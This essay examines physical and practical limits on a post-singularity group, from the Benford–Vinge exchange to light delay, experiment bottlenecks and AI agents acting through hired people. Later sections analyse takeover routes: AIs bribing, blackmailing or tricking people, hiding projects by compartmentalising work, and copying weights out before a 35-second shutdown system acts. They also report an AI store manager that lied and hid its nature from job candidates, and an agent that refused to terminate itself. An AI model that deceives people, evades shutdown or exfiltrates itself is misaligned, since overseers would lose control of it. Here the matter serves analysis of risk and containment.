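# Physical limits on what a post-singularity group could do

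## Benford's objection to the singularity and Vinge's reply

A technological singularity is the point at which minds more capable than humans exist and drive change that people can no longer predict from earlier experience. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularised the idea in the 1980s and 1990s. In 1998 the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford briefly objected that anyone who went through a singularity would still live in the physical universe, where they could not outrun light, would need supplies, and would have to deal with everybody else to get anything physical done. Vinge accepted most of this but rejected the last point, because he thought such a group would soon have its own infrastructure.

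Benford and Vinge were arguing about what might be called a post-singularity group, meaning any set of agents (AI systems, or people whom technology has enhanced or copied into computers) that has passed the singularity while others have not. Together they spent less than a page on how much such a group could do, how soon, and what would stop it, and they gave no numbers.

### What Vinge meant

In *Technological Singularity*, an essay first presented at a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four routes: computers that wake up, large networks that wake up together with their users, links between people and computers so close that the pair counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain.

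After that, progress should speed up, because the new minds would do the inventing and could invent better minds. Vinge compared this to evolution. Natural selection tests a design by letting animals live or die, while humans can run the test in their heads, thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations faster still would be as far ahead of humans as humans are of other animals. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, because without it the world would only get a glut of technology that it never properly absorbed.

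The word "singularity" has caused trouble ever since, because in mathematics it often marks a point where some quantity becomes infinite. Vinge wanted only the looser sense, a point where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description is needed. In his 1998 replies he said several times that he did not expect anything to become infinite, and he conceded that the suggestion of infinity was probably the name's greatest weakness. He claimed only that superhuman intelligence looked plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that its existence would bring forms of progress harder to understand than past ones.

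Growth formulas can become infinite, though, and it takes very little to make them do so. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec worked this out by email in 1999, and More and Kurzweil (2002), in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, give the algebra. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers and V the total power of its computers, and suppose that knowledge grows at a rate equal to V. If V rises in proportion to W, then (leaving out constants)

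dW/dt = W

and knowledge grows exponentially. Its doubling time, the time it takes to double, stays fixed, and on every future date W is finite. Now suppose that spending on computers also rises in proportion to W, so that V goes up as the square of W:

dW/dt = W², which gives W = 1/(t₀ − t)

Here each doubling takes half the time remaining before the date t₀, and W grows without bound as t₀ approaches. Any power of W above one, even 1.01, has the same effect. A mathematical blow-up is therefore weak evidence about the world, because it can depend on a detail of the assumptions that nobody can measure.

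World population followed a formula of the second sort for a long time. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a formula to 24 estimates covering nearly two thousand years, and it gave an infinite population in late 2026. The exact date, Friday, 13 November, was a joke about von Foerster's birthday, the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. The real margin of error was five and a half years either way. The curve matched the actual count until the 1990s, according to Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*. For 2020 the formula gives about 27 billion people, but there were just under 8 billion.

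### The exchange of 1998

The economist Robin Hanson thought that conversations about the singularity wandered too much, so he organized a more focused one. According to *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, including Freeman Dyson, Marvin Minsky and I. J. Good, and 13 did. Vinge replied to them, and two weeks of open debate followed on the Extropians mailing list, whose members hoped to transcend human limits through technology.

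Benford's contribution was two paragraphs long and made four points. It began with a physicist's remark: a "simple resistive term" can make any singularity non-singular, and there always is one. Push a frictionless swing in time with its own rhythm and the simplest equation sends it higher without end. Add friction and it settles at some finite height. The same goes for growth. Put a small drag, b, into the formula above,

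dW/dt = W² − bW³

and W no longer runs to infinity. It levels off at 1/b.

The mathematics is right, but the limit depends on the size of b. If b is one half, W stops at 2; if b is one in a million, W stops at a million. Human population growth also had a resistive term, yet the population rose from 3 billion to more than 8 billion after von Foerster published. Vinge never claimed an infinity, so drag would undermine his argument only if it were large, and Benford did not argue that it would be. Benford said that nothing works perfectly and that glitches and failures of power or support would interrupt the group's departure. Nielsen (1998), in *Singularity*, replied that interruptions may be only temporary.

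Benford next argued that the group would have to protect its physical necessities against "the slings and arrows of outraged humanity", because envy is eternal. This is hard to reconcile with his prediction, a few lines later, that most of humanity would barely be aware that anyone had left. Perhaps he had only a resentful few in mind, but then his objection is much weaker, because a few saboteurs are a much smaller problem than a hostile species.

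Benford also argued that the laws of nature would still apply, so a post-singularity group could not fly faster than light to explore the galaxy. His last point, which started the real disagreement, was that commanding physical power would again depend on "interfacing with the rest of us".

Vinge wondered how the resistive term would show itself, and he remarked that some barriers people regard as immutable may turn out to be misconceptions. He disputed only the last sentence, because he found it plausible that "the transcendent critters would soon have their own infrastructure" and would not depend much on the people who stayed behind.

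Vinge's reply ends there, without defining "infrastructure" or "soon". Infrastructure could mean a generator and a rack of computers, or mines, refineries, chip factories and every trade that keeps them running. "Soon" could mean a week or a century. Hanson pressed for more detail during the two-week mailing list discussion and gave up, complaining that Vinge had dramatic opinions about how fast change would come and was unwilling to elaborate on or defend them.

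Benford did not change his position either. In a later essay, *Fear Not The AI*, he bets that an AI with designs on the world would meet humans on their home ground, "the real material world", where they are an angry, clever and very dangerous animal. He adds that any AI with abilities in that world will get a lot of inspection first. This version of his objection uses no physics. He predicts that people will inspect carefully and fight well, and assumes that the material world will stay human territory, which Vinge denied.

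### More's surge and Bostrom's caveat

The philosopher Max More, a leading Extropian, supplied the detail that Benford had left out. He wrote in Hanson's collection that even a superintelligence would need plenty of money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines. It would have to run experiments and wait for the results, and it would mostly have to work at the pace of the slower organisations around it. Anders Sandberg, another contributor, added that a small group would lack specialists in many fields and would have to hire them. More gave the example of office computers, which businesses used for decades before productivity gains showed, because they first had to rebuild their procedures around the machines. He therefore expected a "surge", in which change would be much faster than people are used to but still continuous.

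More and Kurzweil returned to the subject four years later. More pointed out that steel mills, electricity and the telephone all took decades to go from introduction to widespread effect, and that some software projects failed because companies would not change their habits. He admitted that he had no way to model these obstacles, which might cause a delay of a couple of years or perhaps twenty. Kurzweil answered that the time a new technology needs to reach a quarter of the American population had itself been shrinking.

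Both men were arguing from human customers and human firms, which makes More's case weaker than it looks. Electricity spread slowly in large part because millions of people had to decide to buy it and somebody had to wire the buildings they already owned. A group with its own factories and workers would not have to persuade anyone, but it would still have to run experiments, and a metal part takes just as long to fatigue, and a crop just as long to ripen, whoever runs them. More's list mixes delays that would disappear once the group stopped working through people with delays that would remain, and the argument needs to separate them. Vinge still expected the transition to be very fast, though he called a slow one far safer and hoped for it.

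In 1998, the philosopher Nick Bostrom identified tools as the bottleneck. He wrote that a superintelligence without mature nanotechnology, machines that assemble almost any object molecule by molecule, might still bring about a singularity. But the most radical possibilities, such as turning the Earth into a giant computer in a few days, would have to wait. He added that important features of the world could still change radically in a very short time, and that a superintelligence ought to be able to develop the missing technology quickly.

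Bostrom took a similar view of the speed of light. He felt able to predict that a superintelligence would spread into space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of light speed. He treated light speed as the pace at which the group would expand, whereas Benford had offered it as a reason to expect less of the group.

### Hard limits, practical limits and dependence

This exchange mixes three kinds of constraint. A hard limit follows from known physical law or a mathematical proof and holds whatever the technology. A practical limit comes from present machines, supplies, skills or institutions, and better technology could move it. Dependence means needing other agents' work or permission to survive or act.

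Others can control a group that depends on them only if they have leverage, meaning they can change the group's behaviour by withholding what it needs. A city depends on farmers for food, but no single farmer can force it to repeal a law by refusing to sell. All the farmers together could, if they agreed to and the city had no stored food and no other suppliers.

Benford's comment includes all three kinds of limit. The ban on faster-than-light travel is a hard limit. Glitches and power failures are practical limits, which engineers have been reducing for more than a century with spare parts and backup generators. The need to interface with the rest of humanity is dependence. Protection against attack involves all three, since any mind's need for matter and energy is a hard limit, the thickness of the walls is a practical limit, and the loyalty of human guards is dependence. Because the comment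 lists these limits together, its guess about envy seems as certain as the limit set by relativity.

Each kind also requires different evidence. A hard limit requires a derivation, experiments that support the law behind it, and a calculation of how close the group would come to it, since a limit a billion times above anything the group wants will not constrain it. Practical limits require records of how long factories take to build, how often machines fail, and how fast industries have grown at their fastest, though such records go out of date. Dependence requires an inventory of what the group consumes, who makes it, whether anyone else could, and whether the makers would ever agree to stop. Vinge's reply should be assessed in the same way, because "soon have their own infrastructure" is a prediction that dependence will end, and how soon it ends depends on practical limits.

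The hard limits mostly follow from a few ideas in school physics. Energy is the capacity to lift, heat or move things, and its unit is the joule, roughly what it takes to raise a small apple by one metre. Power is the rate of using energy, and one watt is one joule per second. A resting human body uses about 100 watts and human civilisation about 20 trillion. The Sun puts out about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, some thirteen orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more than civilisation uses.

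Energy can change form, but the total amount is conserved. No machine can put out more energy than it takes in, however clever its design, so every group needs an energy source. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the total disorder of a closed system never decreases. In practice, all the energy a group uses eventually becomes waste heat, which the group has to get rid of. Air and water help carry the heat away on a planet, but a machine in empty space has to radiate it or eject hot material.

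No signal, object or energy travels faster than light in a vacuum, about 300,000 kilometres per second. The light delay, the least time a message needs to cross a distance, is that distance divided by the speed of light. It is about 0.07 seconds for the 20,000 kilometres to the far side of the Earth, a little over eight minutes to the Sun, and more than four years to the next nearest star. Benford's last point, which Vinge disputed, is entirely about who owns the power station, and none of these laws depends on that.

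The first constraint to limit an undertaking depends on its size, and eight cases cover the range. The smallest is a mind in one building that thinks a million times faster than a human. The next three are a group without bodies that acts through people, an AI population that could survive without people, and an industry on Earth that copies itself. The three after that are a computer built around the Sun, travel to other stars and galaxies, and holding one group together across light-years. The last case concerns Vinge's remark about misconceptions and whether a superintelligence could find a way around the known laws of physics.

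## A mind that thinks a million times faster than a human

The mind in the smallest case has ordinary human ability and is unusual only in its speed. The figure of a million comes from hardware. Bostrom pointed out that an artificial neuron can operate a million times faster than a biological one, though a whole mind might be much slower, because each thought may need many operations in a row. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, put the AI systems of 2024 at only roughly 10 to 100 times human speed in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), since they read a page in a couple of seconds and wrote one in about 20. He added that larger models had slowed AI down about as much as better chips had sped it up.

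"Subjective time" here means the time a human would need to do the same thinking. For this mind, it is a million times longer than wall-clock time.

| Event | Outside time | Subjective time |
|---|---|---|
| A signal circles the Earth | 0.134 seconds | 37 hours |
| A cup falls one metre | 0.45 seconds | 5 days |
| A clock ticks off one second | 1 second | 11.6 days |
| A reply comes back from the Moon | 2.6 seconds | 30 days |
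| A reply comes back from the far side of Earth's orbit | 33 minutes | 63 years |
| An experiment runs for a day | 24 hours | 2,700 years |

At a millionfold speedup, light travels 300 metres per subjective second, a little more than an airliner covers in an ordinary second, and a rifle bullet travels about a millimetre.

Such a mind would face long waits, but writers on this subject tend to exaggerate them. Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, quotes a passage in which Bostrom imagines a friend dropping a teacup in front of a mind that runs at only 10,000 times human speed. The mind watches the cup descend "over the course of several hours", but a one-metre fall would seem to take about 75 minutes. The engineer Keith Henson, in *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*, put the wait for a reply from the far side of Earth's orbit at 2,169 years, which is more than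 thirty times too long.

### How large the mind can be

Light delay also limits the size of the mind itself. Suppose one step of thought takes a time t, and every part has to hear from every other part before the next step begins. A signal covers at most ct in that time, where c is the speed of light, so the mind's length L must satisfy

L ≤ ct

A mind at human speed, with steps of 10 milliseconds, could span 3,000 kilometres. At a million times that speed, each step lasts 10 nanoseconds, so the mind has to fit within 3 metres. If every step needs a signal and a reply, the limit halves, and using glass fibre cuts it by another third because light travels more slowly in glass.

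The answer also depends on what counts as a step. Using a longer step, Sandberg (1999) argued in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* that the human mind acts as a whole over hundreds of milliseconds, so a humanlike mind could extend about 30,000 kilometres before delays slowed it down. A mind running a million times faster could extend about 30 metres, so it would still have to fit in one building.

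Sandberg also gave a ratio for comparing different thinking machines:

S = length / (signal speed × time per cycle)

S is the number of cycles that pass while a signal crosses the machine. A brain is about 0.1 metres long, its nerve signals travel at about 100 metres per second, and a cycle takes about a thousandth of a second, so S is about 1. If the brain ran a million times faster with the same size and layout, its signals would have to travel at 100 million metres per second, a third of the speed of light. A machine with the size and layout of a brain could therefore run at most about three million times faster than a brain. To run a billion times faster, it would have to be smaller.

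A mind can be larger if fast local systems do most of the work and slower ones regulate them, as in humans. A person can snatch a hand off a hot stove before the brain as a whole has registered anything. Sandberg conjectured that a very large mind could have many more such levels, with the highest ones running slowest. So ct limits the size of a mind only if all its parts must stay synchronized, and a larger mind would have to make top-level decisions less often.

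Heat is a more practical worry. A human brain uses about 20 watts, so thinking a million times faster with the same energy per thought would take 20 megawatts. Removing that heat would take about 160 litres of water a second, warming by 30 °C, which is routine for a power station but awkward inside a machine 3 metres across. Henson assumed hardware a thousand times more efficient than the brain, so each mind would need only 20 kilowatts and would fit in a 10-centimetre cube.

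Henson then worked out how many such minds could talk as people do on the telephone. If speakers tolerate a two-second delay, as they experience it, for a signal's round trip, they must live within 300 metres of each other. A sphere 300 metres wide, with minds in a single layer over its surface, holds about 28 million of them. They would use roughly a sixth of the world's present electricity supply. Henson proposed sinking the sphere in the deep ocean to cool it. Each tenfold increase in speed reduces the sphere's width tenfold and its population a hundredfold.

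### Whether fast minds would drift apart

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, argued that the effect of a communication delay on culture depends on how much thinking happens during it. When messages took months, groups invented words and customs faster than they could pass them on, so dialects split off and became languages. Now that a message crosses the world in a fraction of a second, cultures are converging again. Cannell argued that a millionfold speed-up in thinking would make messages seem as slow as they were before the telegraph, and a billionfold speed-up would make them seem as slow as in prehistory. Fast minds would then split into countless local cultures, making a world government unlikely or impossible. He also argued that these minds would lose interest in the stars, because they would always gain more from faster computing at home than from a journey that felt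 endless.

Communication delay is a weak argument for disunity on Earth at a million times human speed. A reply from the far side of the planet takes 37 subjective hours. A letter from London to Edinburgh took longer than that in 1800, and Britain stayed one country. At a billion times human speed, the same reply takes more than four years, longer than Magellan's expedition took to sail around the world. Cannell's comparison with the distant past is fair at that speed.

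Limited bandwidth is a better reason to expect drift. A cable that carries a gigabyte per second carries a kilobyte per subjective second, about the speed of a telephone modem around 1990. A single mind does roughly 900 years of thinking in one working day, and a building full of them would produce far more than anyone elsewhere could receive. This is a practical limit, since more cable would help, but the group would need a great deal of cable.

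Cannell's readers objected that the argument assumes machines would get bored as humans do. A mind that finds a wait tedious can run more slowly, or switch itself off until the answer arrives. A mind that expects to live a million times longer may also be a million times more patient. A commenter on Henson's essay noted that Magellan's backers did not sit idle for three years, and that a mind running a thousand times faster could manage a thousand times as many projects.

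Pausing puts a mind at a disadvantage if others gain by staying awake. Henson gives the example of high-frequency trading firms, which moved into buildings beside New York's main internet connection because a few microseconds of delay lost them trades. Fast minds in that sort of competition would fall behind if they slowed down for distant friends, so it could produce the drift that Cannell expected even among minds with endless patience.

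The prediction about the stars is much weaker, because it holds only if every group stays at home. Tim Freeman, another of Henson's commenters, pointed out that even a small or divided community can spread if it founds more than one new community that does the same.

### How much thinking can replace waiting

A mind that must wait 2,700 subjective years for a one-day experiment has good reason to try to work out the answer by thinking. On the blog The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly calls the belief that it could do so "thinkism". Kelly argues that no intelligence could discover how cells age by reading everything published about them, or design a working fusion reactor in a day by thinking about old experiments. In 1998, More had already warned that superfast minds would have to wait for results.

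Amodei made the point more carefully by listing five things that limit what extra intelligence can achieve. The first is the speed of the outside world. Cells take time to grow, hardware takes time to build, and many experiments must be done in sequence because each builds on the last. Second, data can be missing. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Third, some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict far ahead. Fourth, humans impose constraints through laws, habits and governments. Fifth, physical law rules some things out, such as travelling faster than light or unstirring a pudding.

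Of these, only physical law is a hard limit throughout. The human constraints come mostly from depending on other people, and they bind only a group that cares about them or cannot get around them. Amodei is describing an AI that does not want to break laws or hurt people. A ruthless AI could skip ethics review, but it would still have to wait for cells to grow in its experiments.

Chaos puts a nearly hard limit on forecasting, because small errors in a chaotic system grow exponentially. If errors double every day, measurements a million times more precise extend a forecast by only about 20 days, because 20 doublings multiply an error by about a million. Once a mind has extracted all the information in its measurements, thinking faster doesn't improve the forecast.

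Amodei guessed that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He was open to 1,000 years of progress in that time but very sceptical of 100 years in one year, because experiments take time and have to be repeated. He expected intelligence to find ways round most of these bottlenecks eventually, for instance by replacing animal tests with better cell cultures. A critic in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* asked how anyone could be confident that the bottlenecks could not be sped up or avoided. Amodei had not claimed that, so the disagreement is about how long it would take to get round them.

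A little algebra helps here. Suppose a project needs n rounds of research, one after another, and each takes h of thinking and e of experiment. If thinking becomes s times faster, the whole project takes

T = n(h/s + e)

As s grows, the thinking time approaches zero and T approaches ne. If thinking took up nine tenths of the original project, a mind a million times faster would finish in about a tenth of the time, and an infinitely fast mind would finish barely sooner. Beyond that point, more thought helps only if it reduces the number of rounds or the length of each experiment.

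A mind that simulates a physical process instead of observing it still has to wait for the computer. If the mind thinks a million times faster than a human, a processor running at three billion cycles per second completes only 3,000 cycles per subjective second, about the pace of the electronic computers of the 1940s. A calculation that keeps a supercomputer busy for a week takes about 19,000 subjective years.

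Some calculations also grow very quickly with the size of the problem. One example is solving the Schrödinger equation, which governs the electrons in a material. If a computer solves it directly, with space divided into only ten points along each direction, each extra electron multiplies the amount of data by 1,000. A computer a million times larger could therefore handle only two more electrons. Describing the 28 electrons in one sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the smallest unit of table salt, would take 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

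Physicists avoid this problem by using approximations. The computing time for one popular method rises with the cube of the number of electrons, so a computer a million times faster could handle 100 times as many electrons in the same time. For a more accurate method, computing time rises with the fourth power, so the same computer could handle only about 32 times as many. Even the more accurate method's results can differ from the measured electrical properties of simple crystals by about 10%.

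These calculations require an enormous amount of computing, but nobody has proved that better approximations are impossible, and quantum computers may make some of the calculations much easier. Amodei gives the example of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which did far better than decades of physical modelling. But AlphaFold learned from protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, so it reduced the need for future experiments by drawing on a huge number of past ones.

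Choosing experiments better is the more promising way to save time. Amodei notes that biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, a gene-editing tool, but took another 25 years to realise that it could be used to edit genes in general. A quicker or cleverer mind might have realised this decades earlier. Research into research methods still needs experiments, because the way to find out whether a new method works is to try it. A commenter on *Think Twice*, a reply to Kelly, disagreed and claimed that such research needs no experiments at all.

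### Mathematics, the laboratory and the clinic

Mathematics is the easiest test, because e is close to zero. Computation alone can verify a mathematical idea, whereas progress in biology has to go through the laboratory, as The Decoder noted in *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab*. In 2026, AI moved very fast in mathematics. It settled famous problems that had been unsolved for decades, and computers checked many of the proofs.

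In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues (2026) report results from the laboratory that The Decoder described. They connected GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, to a robotic laboratory in Boston to find a cheaper recipe for making proteins in a soup of broken-up bacteria. GPT-5 designed the mixtures, robots made them and measured the protein, and GPT-5 used the results to plan the next round. After six rounds and about 36,000 mixtures, the cost of a test protein had fallen from $698 to $422 per gram, 40% below the best published result.

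The project took six months. Each mixture normally had to incubate for 20 hours, so if all the mixtures in a round incubated at once, the six rounds required only five days of incubation, under 3% of the total. Staff spent much of the remaining time loading chemicals, buying ingredients that GPT-5 had specified, and adjusting the stock solutions after identical mixtures gave wildly different results. The last three rounds took only two months, which suggests that the whole project could have been much shorter.

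The 20-hour incubation time was not fixed either. When equipment was short, Smith and colleagues incubated some mixtures for 6 hours and shook them. OpenAI wrote in *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost* that autonomous laboratories are meant to remove the bottleneck of repeated trials. They can reduce it a lot, but some waiting will remain. For a mind that thinks a million times faster than a human, even the five days of incubation would feel like nearly 14,000 years.

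It is harder to tell how much GPT-5's thinking contributed. The biggest jump in performance came in the fourth round, when the team gave GPT-5 internet access and the best published recipe, and also improved the DNA and the bacterial extract. The team did not compare GPT-5 with human scientists given the same robots and the same six months.

Drug companies report a clearer gain from fewer and faster experiments. Novo Nordisk told Reuters that AI had cut the number of cycles it needs to design, make and test a molecule from about eight to three, and the length of each cycle from eight weeks to four, reducing the total from about 64 weeks to 12 (*AI is shrinking drug discovery timelines Big Pharma says*, 2026). Reducing the number of cycles saved more time than shortening them, as expected if AI helps researchers choose better experiments. Novartis reported a smaller gain, with the average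 time from starting a project to having a drug candidate falling from three years to between 18 months and two years. These are the companies' own figures, and both companies have an interest in appearing modern.

The drug then has to be tested in people. A new medicine typically takes 10 to 15 years to reach the market, so the time Novartis saved is about a tenth of the total. Waqas Haque, a cancer doctor who helped count AI-assisted drugs in trials, told Reuters that he did not expect them to be approved any faster, because human trials and regulators would hold them up. *The Power of the Gatekeeper* (Pearlman, 2026) compares the industry to seven lanes of traffic feeding into one slow toll booth, where having a faster car doesn't help.

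Better thinking could still make clinical trials more productive. Nearly nine in ten drugs fail in trials. If only half failed, the same number of trials would produce about five times as many medicines, but nobody yet knows whether AI-designed drugs fail less often. AI may also make some trials unnecessary. Sanofi said it had skipped a dose-selection study for an asthma drug and saved at least a year.

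Clinical trials are slow partly because many drugs are weak. Amodei points out that researchers need huge studies to measure a treatment that barely works, while the COVID vaccines, which worked very well, won approval in nine months. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the effect size, so a drug that works three times as well needs about a ninth as many. But even a large effect cannot make a trial fast if it takes decades to appear. Amodei concedes that scientists might double the human lifespan within ten years without yet knowing it.

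## A group without bodies that acts through people

The robotic laboratory in Boston needed staff to load its chemicals and buy its ingredients. A group that existed only in data centres would need similar help with everything it did outside them. Whether its members were AI systems or uploaded people, they would also depend on somebody to replace failed chips, generate electricity and pump cooling water. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which warns that superhuman AI could wipe out humanity. In *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?*, on the book's website, they argue that even an AI that cared only about computing would want matter and energy, because the digital realm depends on physical infrastructure.

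Benford said that commanding physical power would depend on dealing with everyone else, and he saw this as a limit. He is clearly right that this group would depend on other people, but it could still be very powerful. Presidents and generals also get almost everything done through others, and they are among the most powerful people alive.

### Ways to act without a body

Yudkowsky and Soares consider the lack of a body a weak barrier. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, they write that an AI that can reach users or the internet can get people's help by paying, blackmailing, tricking or just asking them. They compare such an AI to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. But a jailed boss relies on a gang he built before his arrest and on its members' fear of him, and a warden can cut him off by moving him to a cell without visitors or a phone.

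The simplest way for a group without bodies to act through people is to pay them. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) hire people for physical jobs. Semafor reported more than 11,000 job ads there, including one for counting pigeons in Washington at $30 an hour. One agent helping to run a convention noticed that beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more. The work was patchy at first, and Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) reports that its writer earned nothing. The company's profile at Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, mentions more ambitious trials, such as a laundromat with an AI manager.

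An agent also needs money, and at present that money belongs to a person or company that can cut off access to it. A group that earned its own income would still need someone to own the bank account on paper, but people who set up shell companies find such owners without much trouble.

Persuasion can cost even less. OpenAI switched off its model GPT-4o in 2025, partly to replace it with one that flattered users less, and so many users demanded it back that some OpenAI researchers were surprised. The company restored it for paying customers within days, then removed it from ChatGPT again about six months later, in February 2026. Yudkowsky and Soares note that GPT-4o flattered people by reflex and was not trying to raise an army. They also mention a language model that drew hundreds of people to a Halloween parade that did not exist. Neither model was carrying out a plan, so these cases show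 that people will act on what a machine writes, but not that a machine can direct them.

An AI that already has authority doesn't have to win anyone over, because employees generally do what the manager asks. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that some companies will put AIs in charge of fleets of robots. Lukas Petersson, who runs the start-up Andon Labs, wants large companies to let an AI run a shadow copy of the business to find out how close the AI is to replacing them. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Petersson's guess that AI is two years from running something like Walmart and five from running health care. He is not a neutral forecaster, because his company builds AI-run businesses.

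An AI can control machines on a network without a person in between. With internet access, it can do whatever a remote worker or a hacker can do from a computer, and Yudkowsky and Soares think that software limits today's robots more than hardware does. But there is still a lot of equipment that an AI can't control this way. Petersson joked that he had yet to find a coffee maker with an API, the interface through which one program controls another. Networked machines also wear out, and someone has to bring the spare parts.

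Yudkowsky and Soares go further and suggest that a superintelligence might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory. Whether that would be enough depends on how many experiments it needed. Two assistants could not have prepared all the Boston robots' mixtures by hand in any reasonable time. A superintelligence might need far fewer experiments, but nobody knows how many.

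### A shop with an AI manager

Andon Labs ran one of the best-documented trials of 2026. It signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, handed the project to an AI agent called Luna, and told it to make a profit and spend less than $100,000, according to SFist (2026). Luna had a corporate credit card, a phone number, an email address, internet access and a view through the security cameras.

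Blooloop's *Andon Market* describes what Luna did with them. Luna found painters on Yelp, sent an enquiry, gave instructions over the phone and paid when the job was finished. It found a contractor to build the furniture and put up the shelves. Then it advertised for staff, interviewed candidates by phone and chose whom to hire. An AI agent can therefore get a room painted without hands or special powers of persuasion.

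Luna was a poor manager. SFist reports that it forgot to schedule any staff for opening day. An entry in the OECD's register of AI incidents, *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), adds that it made false statements about the store and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) recounts that in August Luna dismissed a worker who had come late to 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it had written, and Andon's staff had to prompt it to review the case. It left the conversation with the worker to a human. A remaining employee told Pirate Wires (2026) that working under "a damn near non-entity" was the easiest job he had ever had. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes a shop with no customers that was losing money fast.

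The division of power in the shop is more instructive than these blunders, which are a poor guide to a superhuman manager because better models than Luna's came out within months. Luna "effectively acts as the chief executive officer", according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). A blog post in Luna's name, Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, describes dozens of decisions a day, most made without human input. When a tool broke or the strategy was unclear, Luna asked a human "Board". Andon Labs held the lease, formally employed the workers, guaranteed their pay and could have closed the shop at any time.

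Outside institutions did little to interfere. Andon runs a similar business in Sweden, a café with an AI manager and human baristas. It passed a government labour inspection, Petersson told Lichtenberg. Andon expects that humans will eventually be unable to stay in the loop and that its guarantees to workers will then become unworkable.

### Dependence and leverage

Luna depended on both its painters and Andon Labs, but only Andon Labs could control it. If a painter had refused the job, Luna would have gone back to Yelp to find another.

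Rulers are in much the same position. A king who cannot cook depends on his cooks for every meal and on his soldiers for his throne, yet cooks rarely set policy and most soldiers follow orders. The people who serve a ruler constrain him only if they know what they are serving, can coordinate a refusal, and can endure the consequences of refusing.

An organisation can easily withhold knowledge from its workers. During the Second World War, tens of thousands of people worked at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and most of them learned that they were helping to make an atomic bomb only when one fell on Hiroshima. Each had seen only a small part of the work, such as a few dials or a length of pipe. A group in data centres could divide its projects in the same way and hide its part in them. Luna has already done a little of this by not telling job candidates it was an AI when it judged that doing so would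 hurt its chances of hiring them, according to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*. Big projects are harder to disguise, because tax inspectors, insurers, neighbours and the electricity company all see part of them.

Refusing together is harder when more people have to agree. Thousands of strangers who each run one errand for an AI agent have no way to strike together, and the agent needs only one of them to say yes. The few companies that make the most advanced chips, or the one utility that supplies a data centre, could do far more damage by refusing. But with so few companies, the agent would also have fewer people to bribe, threaten or charm.

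Competition makes coordination harder even among people who want it. OpenAI argues that a laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground to its rivals (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026), and it said its own pause in training put it at a competitive disadvantage. It therefore wants several laboratories to adopt the same rules. The proposal does not specify what level of ability would trigger the first check or how a laboratory would pass it.

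Refusing can also do too much harm. Soldiers who disobey may be executed. A power company that cuts off a data centre itself risks only losing a large customer and being sued, but the cutoff may also shut down the hospital records and payroll systems that run in the same building.

All three conditions held for Andon Labs. Its founders knew what Luna was, there were only two of them, and closing the shop would have cost them little more than the rest of the lease. A group that ran half a country's deliveries would be much harder to stop, even if it hired people in the same way.

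### Who can switch it off now

People have the most leverage inside the company that runs the computers. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every job producing model output on the company's research computers. It can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if Control Room itself goes down, so a model could not keep running by disabling it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes the wider scheme, which includes keeping models in sandboxes, or closed computing environments, during research.

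In 35 seconds, a mind running at 10 to 100 times human speed could do between six minutes and an hour of thinking, and one running at a million times human speed could do 13 months. But to leave the building, its data would still have to travel through a cable. If a model consists of a trillion learned numbers at one byte each, copying all of it over a connection that carries a gigabyte per second takes about 17 minutes, so only 3.5% would get out in 35 seconds. The same bandwidth limit that would make fast minds diverge would also help people contain one.

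However, the 35 seconds begin only when someone decides to act, so a model that nobody suspects has much longer. One company's system also cannot stop a copy on somebody else's computers.

Whoever controls the computers an agent runs on can stop it without its consent, which is more reliable than asking it to stop. When a Fortune journalist asked Vendo, another of Andon's agents, to terminate itself and hand control back to a human, it refused. This may have been ordinary caution rather than the self-preservation instinct Petersson mused about, since Vendo had also just rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper, and an agent that quit whenever a stranger told it to would be useless.

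Governments move more slowly. CPO Magazine describes a proposed US law that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down a model that got out of control and posed a serious threat. A developer that failed to shut one down when required could face fines of up to $20 million a day. The fine gives the developer a strong reason to shut the model down, but it doesn't help if the developer no longer can. Illinois has passed a bill that gives developers 72 hours to report critical safety failures. In that time, a mind running at 100 times human speed could do 300 days of thinking.

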